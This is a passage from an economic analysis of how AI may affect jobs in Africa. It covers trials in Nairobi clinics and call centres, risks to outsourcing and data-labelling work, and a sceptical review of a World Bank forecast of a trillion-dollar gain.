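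*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared almost 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI program that checked their decisions made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The improvement is valuable and nobody lost a job to the program, but the clinics had no obvious reason to hire more people. OpenAI worked on the study and supplied the model, so an independent replication would be useful.

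Both trials used AI systems that are now old. Newer ones might give the struggling business owners better advice, but it would take another trial to find out.

### Outsourcing and data labelling

Among the jobs that African governments have been trying to attract, AI most directly threatens those in outsourcing. Companies in Nairobi, Kigali and Accra answer customers' questions and process documents for foreign clients. In 2025, the consultancies Caribou and Genesis Analytics estimated that AI could affect up to 40 per cent of the tasks in Africa's outsourcing industry by 2030, and that women's tasks were more at risk than men's.

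AI can reduce hiring even when it makes each worker more productive. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, for *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An AI assistant helped them resolve 15 per cent more problems per hour, and beginners gained the most. If a call centre in Nairobi achieved the same gain, 870 agents could do the work of 1,000. The centre would keep all 1,000 only if lower costs brought in enough new business. Since the study, AI systems have become much better at handling such conversations alone, so the older estimates of risk may be too low.

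Data labelling is a job that AI created. Workers draw boxes around cars in photographs, mark abusive text or rate a chatbot's answers, and developers use the results as training data. The work is digital and new, so it fits the Bank's definition well, but it can be badly paid and insecure. In March 2024, the American company Scale AI closed its labelling platform, Remotasks, to workers in Kenya at short notice. Developers also increasingly use AI for simple labelling and pay people for specialised knowledge instead. This change may benefit Kenyan doctors and lawyers, but probably not school-leavers who used to draw boxes.

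### How plausible is the forecast?

One argument for optimism is that Africa has a shortage of specialists, so AI might replace fewer people there than in Europe and add more services. If a rural clinic that has never had a radiologist starts using AI to read X-rays, no radiologist there loses a job. The clinic can treat more patients, and it may need more nurses to do so. Many places also lack farm advisers, accountants and teachers.

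Fast internet also offers a good precedent. Hjort and Poulsen's *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019) compared places in 12 countries that undersea cables had connected with places not yet connected. Employment rose substantially in the connected places, including among less educated workers, with little sign that the jobs had simply moved from elsewhere. Companies also became more productive, and new ones opened. AI might spread faster than the cables did, because many Africans could use it on phones they already own.

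The World Bank's *Jobs, Small AI, and Private Capital* (2026), a summary of its annual meetings, presents "small AI" as part of the response to a jobs gap facing 1.2 billion young people. The term means cheap programs for particular tasks that run on ordinary devices, which avoids much of the need for large data centres. UNECA's *Economic Report on Africa 2026* (2026) likewise argues that new technologies can create jobs and let countries skip stages of development. AI has advanced so quickly since June 2025 that $25 trillion may be too low an estimate of the global gain. If the true figure were $50 trillion, Africa would need only 2 per cent of it to reach $1 trillion.

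The main problem for this argument is that Africa attracts very little AI investment. The OECD's *Harnessing AI in finance for financial inclusion in Africa* reports more than $100 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2024 and only one notable African deal, worth less than $100 million. That deal was under 0.1 per cent of the total, while Africa's share of the gains in the forecast is 4 per cent. A country can benefit from AI it did not pay to develop, as the cables' users did, but it still needs electricity, devices and people who can adapt the software.

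The Bank's own index is another reason for the same doubt. Africa scores 32 out of 100 for readiness, against 68 for the G20, and only 22 for compute. The report treats these scores as gaps that governments can close, but power grids and schools take many years to improve, and the roadmap allows about two years for its first phase.

The forecast for agriculture looks especially high. If farming makes up about a sixth of Africa's output in 2035, it would be worth $700 billion in the baseline, so a gain of $200 billion would be an increase of nearly 30 per cent. Fabregas, Kremer and Schilbach reviewed trials of farm advice sent to mobile phones in *Realizing the Potential of Digital Development* (2019) and found that the advice raised yields by about 4 per cent. AI can give more specific advice than those text messages did, and it can also help with credit, storage and sales. But farmers can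 follow advice about fertiliser only if they can afford to buy it.

On current evidence, the low scenario of $250 billion is easier to defend than $1 trillion. At the same ratio of jobs to output, it would create about 10 million jobs. Rapid progress in AI makes a larger gain in output possible but does not guarantee more jobs, because it also lets foreign companies automate work they now send to Nairobi.
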